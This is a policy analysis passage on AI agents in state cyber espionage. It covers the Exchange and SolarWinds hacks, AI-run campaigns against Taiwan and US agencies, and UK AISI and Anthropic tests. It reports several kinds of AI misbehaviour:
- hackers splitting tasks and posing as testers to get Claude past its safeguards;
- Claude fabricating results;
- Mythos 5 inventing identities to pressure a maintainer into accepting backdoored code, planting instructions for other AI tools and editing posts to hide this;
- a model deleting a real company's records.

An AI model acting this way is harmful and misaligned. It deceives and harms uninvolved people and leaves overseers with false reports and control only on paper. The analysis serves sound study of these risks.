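An access-only tasking would have permitted almost all of the Exchange hacking. Breaking into a server and leaving a way back in counts as gaining and keeping access, and an order not to disrupt anything doesn't limit how many servers an agent may enter. A collection agent that learned the flaw it was using was about to be patched would have the same reason as the hackers to break into more servers quickly, and it could do so with much less effort. To prevent that, its controllers would have to limit which organisations it may enter and how many.

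### How many victims?

On 5 March KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that at least 30,000 organisations in the United States had been hacked. Two experts who had briefed American officials put the worldwide total at hundreds of thousands of servers. In July the British government said the attacks had affected over a quarter of a million servers, while the White House referred to tens of thousands of computers and networks. In 2026 the FBI put the number of American organisations affected at more than 12,700.

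These numbers probably measure different things. A server could be open to attack without having been breached, and "affected" may cover both cases. ESET counted only servers where it had detected an intruder's tool. It found more than 5,000 in over 115 countries, but it could see only machines that ran its products. The FBI's number comes after years of investigation and is probably the most reliable for the United States, though it covers only the campaign directed by the MSS.

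By any of these counts, most victims probably had little intelligence value. KrebsOnSecurity saw parts of a victim list that included credit unions, public utilities, and police, fire and rescue units. A government expert told the site that the hacking was "reckless" and out of character for Chinese state hackers, who usually picked specific targets.

### The openings left behind

The intruders left each server with a web shell, a small program that lets someone control the machine through a web browser. Microsoft's patches fixed the original flaws but did not remove the web shells, many of which were weakly protected. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) describes passwords that were easy to guess and written into the code. A criminal who found one of these web shells could therefore take over the server without exploiting any flaw.

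On 5 March, ESET saw a group that uses other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency begin installing its software on servers that earlier intruders had attacked. The group may have used those intruders' web shells, but ESET could not tell. A week later, Microsoft warned that others were trying to plant ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

Alperovitch and Ward expected a "massive surge" of ransomware within weeks. Some attacks followed, but apparently not on that scale, and the White House later said the incident could have been substantially worse. Particular attacks are also hard to attribute to the web shells, because a gang could use the same flaws to break into any unpatched server itself.

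Microsoft said that 92 percent of its customers had protected their servers against the flaws by the end of March. Hundreds of web shells remained in the United States, however, and on 13 April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed them with a court's permission. The FBI copied each web shell, then used it to send the server a command to delete only that file. It did not repair the flaws or look for anything else the hackers had installed. It tried to notify the owners by email, or through their internet providers if it had no email address.

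The FBI also changed software on other people's computers, through backdoors that foreign spies had installed. But it knew which file to delete and where to find it, and a judge had approved the operation. An AI agent told to "secure the server" might instead have installed Microsoft's patches, restarted the machine and interrupted the owner's email.

### What the governments objected to

On 19 July 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain, NATO and others issued coordinated statements. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) said with "a high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) were responsible. It complained of the "significant remediation costs" for mostly private-sector victims.

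The UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern* called the attack reckless, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021) called it "unprecedented and indiscriminate". The EU's objection was the most specific. Its declaration, which Norway's foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet) reprinted as *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021), said the compromise had given access to many other hackers, who were still exploiting it. It also mentioned economic losses and "spill-over" effects on society.

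All of these complaints could apply to an operation whose only purpose was to read email. The governments also objected to some other Chinese spying. The EU separately denounced two other hacking groups for espionage and the theft of intellectual property, and Britain asked China to reaffirm its promise not to steal trade secrets. But the Exchange campaign stood out for the number of bystanders it affected and the condition in which the intruders left those bystanders' servers. Dominic Raab, the British foreign secretary, spoke of "systematic cyber sabotage", although the British statement described the purpose as large-scale espionage.

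The allies differed on whom to blame. The EU said only that the activity came "from the territory of China", and NATO merely acknowledged that some of its members had accused the Chinese state, according to The China Project's *U.S. and allies accuse China of ‘malicious cyber activity’*. China denied the accusation.

None of the joint statements imposed penalties on China. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* pointed to the allies' deep business ties with China. The United States announced charges against four MSS hackers that day, but for a different campaign. In Silverado's *Was the White House's Response to the Microsoft Exchange Servers Enough?*, Alperovitch and Ward argued that public blame was not enough and called for sanctions on Chinese officials.

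### SolarWinds: a more careful operation, and sanctions

Three months earlier, the United States had sanctioned Russia partly over an operation in which the hackers took much more care with bystanders. In 2020 hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in an update to network-management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations received the update. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

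Alperovitch and Ward write that the Russians sent a command that permanently disabled the backdoor for 99 percent of the potential victims. The Russians probably did this to stay hidden, since using more networks increases the chance of discovery. It also left criminals far fewer openings than the Exchange campaign did.

On 15 April 2021 President Joe Biden expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff. The Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies that it said supported the intelligence services, and it barred American banks from buying Russian government bonds directly from the issuer. The White House said that the SolarWinds operation had let the SVR spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, and that private victims faced unusually high costs. The Treasury added that Russia had a history of reckless and disruptive cyber operations. The measures were also a response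 to election interference and other Russian conduct, so it isn't clear what the United States would have done about SolarWinds alone.

Alperovitch and Ward had argued against such a response a month before. They considered SolarWinds the kind of operation that the US government would be "extremely proud of" if its own agencies had carried it out. They compared it to the CIA's secret purchase in 1970 of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to foreign governments. Owning the company let American intelligence read its customers' messages for decades. Alperovitch and Ward accepted the usual penalties for spying, such as expelling intelligence officers, but thought going further would be hypocritical and would leave Russia with no incentive to be careful next time. Adams and colleagues, writing after the sanctions, also thought SolarWinds was careful spying of a kind the United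 States does itself.

The American complaint about cost is fair. An organisation that had installed the tainted update could not assume that the Russians had left it alone, and had to pay someone to check. But Alperovitch and Ward seem right about incentives. A government comparing the two cases could conclude that punishment depended more on relations with Washington than on how carefully the spies had behaved.

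### Why a victim may expect the worst

The White House's phrase "potentially disrupt" described what Russia could have done with its access. Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why governments think this way. The title adapts the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both may end up less secure even though neither wanted a fight.

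Buchanan argues that computer intrusions make this problem acute. A government that wants to be able to disrupt an enemy's network during a war usually has to break in long before, because finding a way in and learning the network take time. A government that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in, since it can learn what a rival's hackers are planning from the rival's network. Both kinds of intrusion look much the same to the state that discovers them. If that state wrongly assumes the intruder is only spying, it may lose its power grid or military communications in a crisis, so it has good reason to prepare for an attack.

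An accidental outage makes this worse, because the victim can no longer point out that nothing broke. Adams and colleagues warn that a lazy or mediocre spy can cause damage that the victim mistakes for an attack, which can lead to escalation nobody wanted.

Victims can judge an intruder's purpose partly from the kind of network it chose, as two more recent Chinese campaigns show. In February 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned that a group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Water companies, for example, hold few secrets that would interest a foreign ministry. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war, partly because its targets did not fit ordinary intelligence-gathering.

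Salt Typhoon, a group that became widely known later that year, had broken into American telephone companies in what looks like classic espionage. It collected call records and reached systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps, similar to the equipment that the intruders in Athens had exploited.

*A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) argues that Washington should treat Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon differently, because states grudgingly accept espionage for national security. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (Herpig, 2025) draws on that paper and similarly describes Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage but short of armed conflict.

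The distinction is useful, but neither campaign falls entirely on one side of it. Someone who controls a telephone company's routers may be able to shut them down as well as copy their traffic. Allied governments have also described such spying as a threat to essential services. In August 2025, *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), linked three Chinese companies to a campaign that overlapped with Salt Typhoon and targeted foreign governments and "critical networks". The United States had already sanctioned one of the companies in January.

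American law also allows the military to enter foreign networks in "preparation of the environment", which could look much like Volt Typhoon to the target country. A foreign government that finds an American collection agent in its power company's network has little reason to assume that the agent is there only to collect intelligence.

### Do cyber operations lead to wider conflict?

Cyber operations have seldom escalated disputes between states so far. Herpig summarises research suggesting that states mostly use them as "pressure relief", limited actions that let a government respond to a rival without making the underlying dispute worse. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, whom Herpig cites, reached a similar view from simulations and surveys. The responses to SolarWinds and Exchange fit this pattern, since they consisted of sanctions, expulsions, criminal charges and public criticism.

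The record is too short to rule out rare disasters. Herpig uses a European database that lists 268 publicly known incidents involving state responsibility between January 2020 and June 2025, excluding the war between Russia and Ukraine. Even if none had led to military retaliation, a common statistical rule of thumb would allow a true rate of retaliation as high as 3 ÷ 268, or about 1.1 percent. That calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent and alike, which they are not.

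Most of this experience also comes from times of relative calm. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Herpig cites for the pressure-relief view, warned that it may be only a matter of time before changing geopolitics makes cyber operations escalatory. An outage at a foreign ministry would carry a greater risk of escalation during a border clash than in a calm period.

The reassuring theory also fits accidents poorly. A cyber operation can relieve pressure if the government behind it chooses a response small enough for its rival to tolerate. But when a collection agent stops a ministry's mail by mistake, nobody has chosen the size or timing of the damage.

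### Silence, a private warning or an admission

Suppose the agent in the ministry example has taken down the mail server, and its controllers know this. Their government can say nothing, warn the ministry privately, or admit the operation publicly.

Governments usually stay silent, and this often works. Silence protects their access, their tools and other operations that use the same tools. Belgium never got an apology over Belgacom, and Britain faced no obvious consequences. But the ministry's technicians then have to find the fault themselves, which may take days, and its leaders have to guess what the fault means. If they later find the implant, they may take the silence as a sign that the outage was deliberate.

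The government could privately tell the ministry that it was gathering intelligence and had not meant to stop the mail, and explain how to get the server working again. This would shorten the outage and might prevent a dangerous guess about the government's intentions. It would also end the operation, and the ministry could publish the message or use the technical details to find the same implant elsewhere. An anonymous tip sent through the software's manufacturer would protect more secrets and still help with the repair, but it would not explain the intruder's intentions.

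The ministry might not believe the warning either, because a government preparing an attack would say the same thing. The warning is more convincing if the sender gives up something useful, such as a complete list of the machines it has entered. Governments do sometimes give up useful access. After the Exchange campaign, the NSA found other flaws in the same software and reported them to Microsoft instead of keeping them for its own spying.

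A private admission can also sound like a threat. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions. The Americans present took this as a warning about US support for Taiwan. A government trying to explain an accident would have to be much plainer and use a channel that the other side already trusts. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use the communications link between their nuclear risk reduction centres to ask about worrying cyber incidents. A government without such an arrangement might have to rely on an ambassador or intelligence officer whom the other side has no reason to believe.

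Of the three options, a public admission makes responsibility clearest but is the hardest to take back. It gives the victim evidence for any legal claim, invites other countries to ask whether the same agent has been in their networks, and makes it harder for the victim's leaders to let the matter drop. In Athens, the Greek government could hint at the US embassy's involvement and then hold a friendly lunch with the ambassador, which would have been much more awkward if Washington had confessed. An admission may still be justified if the ministry is about to blame, or retaliate against, a country that had nothing to do with the outage.

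If the outage ends within an hour and the two countries are not in a crisis, silence is probably least likely to cause further trouble. A private warning makes more sense when the mail is still down or the countries are already in a crisis. The controllers would then need to get a senior official's approval within hours and know exactly what their agent had done. The warning would make matters worse if they said the agent had entered only the mail server and the ministry then found it on nine other machines.

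## State espionage run by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

The first publicly known spying campaign carried out mostly by an AI agent came to light in 2025. The agent's record of its own actions contained fabrications, which matters because a government that has to explain an outage depends on that record. Intrusions into Taiwanese and American government systems followed in 2026. Company researchers or officials have linked all of these operations to China.

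### The campaign Anthropic found

In mid-September 2025, the American company Anthropic noticed hackers using its AI model, Claude, to break into organisations around the world. Nearly everything known about the operation comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

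The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning for flaws or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also got Claude to comply by claiming that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were using it to test defences.

These tricks got the hackers past Claude's safeguards, and they could also have made an accident more likely. A copy of Claude that sees only one small job can hardly judge what the whole operation is doing to a server. A model that believes it is running an authorized test has some reason to assume that the server's owner, unlike a spy's target, knows about the test and has people ready to restart a crashed machine.

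People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers had to approve the move from surveying a network to exploiting it, and the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines. They also decided which data to take and keep. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, the person worked at most a sixth as long as Claude.

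In the database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details and created a hidden user account so that the hackers could return. It then downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. Anthropic lists only one human step, at the end, so Claude apparently created the account before anyone reviewed its work. Adding an account is one of the milder changes an intruder can make, and much less risky than patching a running telephone exchange. But the approval points covered how far the operation went and what it took, and apparently not what Claude could change on a victim's machine.

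Anthropic did not publish the hackers' instructions to Claude, so it is unclear whether they prohibited disruption. The group clearly wanted intelligence, and an access-only tasking would have permitted every step Anthropic describes.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An invented password mostly wastes time, but if an agent wrongly reported that a mail server was running normally, its controllers might not learn of an outage until it was in the news. Anthropic does not mention any error of this kind.

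Anthropic does not mention any disruption, but the company could see only how the hackers used Claude, not what happened on the victims' machines. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the operation's impact as unknown. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. If those teams broke something later, Anthropic would probably not have known.

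Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not name the victims, so it is impossible to say how their governments responded.

### Taiwan, July 2026

The evidence from Taiwan comes from an online archive of 1,395 files that belonged to the attackers' hacking system. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, found the archive, and the *Financial Times* reported the company's findings on 12 August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that report, *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI...* (2026), the attackers built the system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two AI-agent programs that anyone can download for free.

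The campaign ran for four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. When one way in failed, the agents tried another. The attackers then extended the campaign to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers.

It isn't clear whether a person chose those extra targets or the agents found them by following connections from the first ones. An access-only tasking that doesn't name the permitted organisations would allow either. The difference would matter a great deal to Taiwan, because spies ordinarily target personnel records, but an intruder in seven energy companies looks more like Volt Typhoon, the group that American agencies accused of preparing to disrupt essential services.

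Dream's researchers call this the first observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. "End-to-end autonomous" refers to how many of the steps the agents carried out. Someone still had to build the system and direct it at Taiwan, and that person may have been watching throughout. The theft of personnel records suggests an order to collect intelligence, although the wording of any order does not seem to be public.

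The published findings cover stolen accounts and records but no outages. However, the attackers' files are weak evidence that none occurred. If an agent's scan had frozen a server, its log might have shown only a failed connection. Taiwan's government could check its own records for outages, but it does not seem to have published a detailed account.

### Artex and the American agencies

Artex is a tool whose AI agents turn a goal described in ordinary words into commands. It has no model of its own, so the user connects one. Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, released it in the summer of 2026, supposedly to help organisations test their defences. According to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026), the developer acknowledged on 8 October that criminals and others had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and later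 took down the code. By then copies were circulating, and a commercial version also exists.

The US government has said fairly little officially. On 1 December, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools. The incidents affected federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. Four days later, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of largely automated attacks on government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI document uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because of an executive order. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not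 identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted, and that it announced no charges.

*China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of 4 December. Officials told the newspaper that hackers tied to China most likely used Artex to breach several government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI, and they are more confident of this than they were in November. Some officials and experts also think the same hackers probably breached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. It is still unclear how serious the breaches were.

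Security and technology companies provide some support for this. Microsoft has found that Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies, and other Chinese state-aligned groups use Artex. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the *Times* its research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google saw intruders use a similar tool, Cairn, against American aerospace companies. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers used Cairn to break into universities in Asia and allegedly discovered a previously unknown software flaw while doing so.

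All this makes it plausible that Chinese state hackers ran the operations against the American agencies. But the presence of Artex is weak evidence that a state was behind a particular break-in, because criminals use it too. An FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

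The hackers' instructions to the agents in the American cases are not public. The kind of access they gained suggests spying, but a database of criminal records could also interest someone who wanted to alter it. Accounts of human supervision differ. Greig writes that such tools need little human involvement once someone sets the objectives. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news digest summarising another outlet's report, says people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. Greig is describing what the tools can do, and a careful hacker might well supervise one more closely than it requires.

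Washington's public response has been mostly technical advice. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, says that the White House and the FBI did not immediately comment and that CISA declined to. China's embassy did not respond, though Beijing usually denies such allegations. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA after its job cuts. It is too early to conclude that the United States has decided to tolerate the intrusions, since Washington and its allies took until July 2021 to formally blame China for the Exchange hacking, which had become public that March.

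### The shutdown at the Agriculture Department

One of the American intrusions led to disruption. On Monday 16 November, the part of the Agriculture Department that deals with farm production reported a breach affecting its mapping, payment and contracting systems, and said they were shut down until further notice. The Iowa Farmers Union, quoted in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026), said the disruption seemed to be in its fifth day by that Friday. The outage came while farmers were selling crops and animals, repaying loans and finishing the year's accounts. Richard Fordyce, the responsible undersecretary, called the incident a "cyberthreat" and expected most systems back within days.

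DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, report that staff at the US Department of Agriculture took systems down after its security centre discovered an intrusion. The hackers do not seem to have crashed anything themselves. At that point nobody knew who they were or whether they had stolen any data. Officials now suspect China-linked hackers. If that is right, and the hackers were there to spy, this is a public example of AI-run espionage that ended in a serious outage.

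It also shows that collection can cause disruption without a crash, a faulty persistence change or an opportunistic action, when the victim finds the intruder and turns off its own systems to be safe. Ordering the agent not to disrupt anything does not prevent this, since the agent can fully obey and still be noticed. Its controllers can only make a shutdown less likely, by keeping the agent quiet and getting it out early, or limit the harm, by keeping it away from systems that people cannot do without for a week.

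Victims also shut down systems after human intrusions, but agents may make this more common because they can be easy to detect. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, told the news site Nextgov/FCW, "You can move very, very fast, but you're trading off on stealth". The signs of Artex listed by the FBI support this. They include sudden bursts of network traffic, new account names created within seconds, and sometimes the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. A state service would presumably remove the label, but it would be harder to hide the traffic without slowing down.

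Speed also changes how defenders react. The FBI recommends that organisations set their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected computers automatically, and have people review the decision afterwards. This is sensible when an intruder can gain high-level access in under three hours, as the FBI says some Artex users have. But if the agent in the ministry example triggered such a defence while copying mail, the system would isolate the mail server within seconds, and the ministry would lose its email without anyone on either side having chosen that outcome.

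The Agriculture Department's outage should be considered separately from the other American outages that month. Officials attributed most of the others to technical problems, and there is no good reason to blame agents for them.

### Why the lack of reported damage proves little

Otherwise, the public accounts of these state-linked campaigns describe stolen information but no damaged machines. This is mildly encouraging, because someone would probably have noticed if agents had damaged most of the servers they entered.

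But a much lower accident rate could easily have escaped attention. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Suppose there were five, and that an agent has a 20 percent chance of causing an outage each time it breaks in. If the intrusions are independent, there is still about a one-in-three chance that none of them would cause an outage (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so five intrusions without an outage are weak evidence against a risk that high. No intelligence service would knowingly accept a 20 percent chance of knocking out a foreign ministry's mail.

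Nobody has shown that the known intrusions caused no disruption, either. A victim may see an outage without connecting it to an intruder, as Belgacom did at first. Spy agencies that have been breached also have little reason to disclose what stopped working. And we can't learn from a four-day campaign like the one in Taiwan whether a hidden change would conflict with a software update months later.

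Another reason for caution is CISA's judgement that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change hackers' techniques. If so, an agent's scan might be no more likely to crash a server than the same scan run by a person, but more scans would still mean more crashes in total.

### American and allied operations

Much less is public about how Western governments use agents to spy. The companies that produced most of the evidence above are American or Israeli, and they have commercial and political reasons to disclose more about Chinese hackers than about their own governments' operations. The published cases therefore can't show whether China uses agents more than its rivals do or takes less care with them.

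There are signs of American interest. Cyber Command wants a much larger AI budget, Lin's company works in the field, and the August 2026 memorandum could bring private firms' agents into operations against foreign criminals. But these signs don't show what an agent does on a foreign server. Determining whether an American collection agent has ever caused an outage would require the kind of records that Anthropic and Dream happened to obtain about other people's agents.

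### A forecast of wider damage

Some policy researchers expect much more capable systems, which they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, with about the skill of a sophisticated criminal group and possibly that of an intelligence agency. The researchers extrapolate from recent trends in AI capabilities to a reasonable guess that such agents will become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They call this extrapolation naive and warn that it depends on progress continuing at the same rate.

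The researchers worry about off-target effects partly because much simpler programs have caused them. In 1988, the Morris worm, which copied itself from machine to machine, infected roughly a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did damage far beyond what its makers seem to have expected. The researchers argue that autonomy increases this danger because an agent might pursue the wrong goal, an outsider might sabotage it, or a mistake might spread through a group of agents working together. They think cheaper operations would also tempt governments to enter more military networks, where an accident could affect systems connected to the command of nuclear weapons. They expect fear of escalation to restrain governments somewhat.

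The forecast's prediction that operations would become cheaper and more numerous has held up well. Eight agents assembled from free software worked through 21 Taiwanese government systems in four days, and people with little technical skill can use Artex to attack several organisations at once. The researchers expected criminals to gain such abilities as costs fell, and criminals were using Artex within months of its release. The Anthropic campaign is weaker evidence because the researchers had already treated it as a possible early example when they made the forecast.

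There is much less evidence of wider accidental damage. The known agents do not appear to have spread by themselves as the Morris worm did. GTG-1002 relied on accounts that Anthropic could close, and a person or a company could presumably have stopped the other campaigns' agents by shutting down the computers that ran them. That would be harder for an outsider if the hackers ran the model on their own machines. The campaigns did reach far beyond their first targets, most strikingly in Taiwan, but the attackers may have intended this, and reaching more organisations does not necessarily damage them.

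None of these cases shows an agent escaping its controllers, which the researchers consider unlikely with early systems, or attacking an unintended target. However, an agent did attack an unintended target in a British government test in July 2026. The months-long operations described in the forecast remain largely untested, and they are the most likely to expose a bad persistence change.

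## The UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026: attacks nobody ordered

Outsiders cannot tell whether the agents used in Taiwan and the United States exceeded their orders. A July 2026 test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers better evidence, because the testers knew exactly what they had asked for. AISI gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and some attacked real people who had nothing to do with it.

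### What the agents did

AISI ran seven models through 122 runs to compare two of the simulated networks it uses for such exercises. The agent only had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, which is close to an access-only tasking. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most that the models could do.

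UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but had only 44 runs between them.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant instructions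 that their AI coding tools might follow.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had limited real-world effects and that the outcome sometimes depended on one person's vigilance.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave like this. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced each other, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

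The attacks began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within an hour. The test design gave the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions allowed the agents to reach strangers, but don't explain why the agents chose to deceive them.

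### Why they did it

AISI believes the agents were only trying to complete the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the test's limits. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive methods, including unacceptable ones. But this does not fully explain the attacks, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

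A collection agent could easily end up in a similar position. If the foreign ministry has changed its passwords and fixed the flaw the agent was supposed to use, there may be no way to complete the task that the controllers would approve of.

AISI also had not told the agents to leave strangers on the internet alone or to avoid deceiving people. The institute says it had not been clear before that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The instructions did list some things as out of bounds, but not the maintainer, an unrelated programmer whom nobody would think to include. When researchers later questioned Mythos 5, it very occasionally treated this omission as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

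There had been some warning. In April, Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes took "concerning actions to work around obstacles". On 21 July, four days before the attacks began, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

### Replaying the attack

One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in October by replaying the attack with better information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

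An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 facts, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while another AI system invented the responses so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 replays for each even number of facts from zero to 16, or 225 in all.

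The added facts did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked the maintainer or prepared to in all 25 replays.

The researchers also stopped Mythos 5 and asked it directly about the attack. Once the summary contained about four of the facts, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It could recognise the problem when asked, but it did not act on that knowledge while working. Controllers may therefore learn little about what a collection agent will do by asking it whether it would take down a ministry's mail.

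An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The researchers note that such limits would normally appear in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary of its work, so the result may not be typical.

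Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often defended its conduct with invalid arguments, of which the researchers identified 15 kinds. In one, it treated a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they didn't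 have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

Anthropic largely agrees about what went wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed the summer's incidents on poor security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic's later assessment of the British test called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

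### Other attacks on outsiders

Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests, and in September it published a study of four incidents in which Claude models broke into strangers' systems while trying to retrieve a flag. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to touch.

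In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with the same name. It downloaded the real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Deleting records is a cyber effect, so this is a public example of an agent destroying data when its task was only to fetch some. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was the intended target. When Anthropic replayed the incident and added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.

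Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new software for danger. One of these systems leaked a credential, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. In another incident, an unreleased research model's assigned target shut down on schedule, so the model broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to other people. It stopped after recognising a real company's name, but this was probably luck. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

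Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the model classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as coming from real systems in about 1 percent of its steps.

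For anyone writing an access-only tasking, the most useful result is that reminders about scope became less effective as the model took more steps. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55 percent when it had taken one step since the reminder, and 40 percent when it had taken three.

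A test by Anthropic may help to explain why the 16 added facts in AISI's replays had no effect. In Anthropic's test, the latest output that Mythos 5 saw stated plainly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. The model then abandoned its original route every time, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A fact in a long summary may have less influence than one that has just appeared, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

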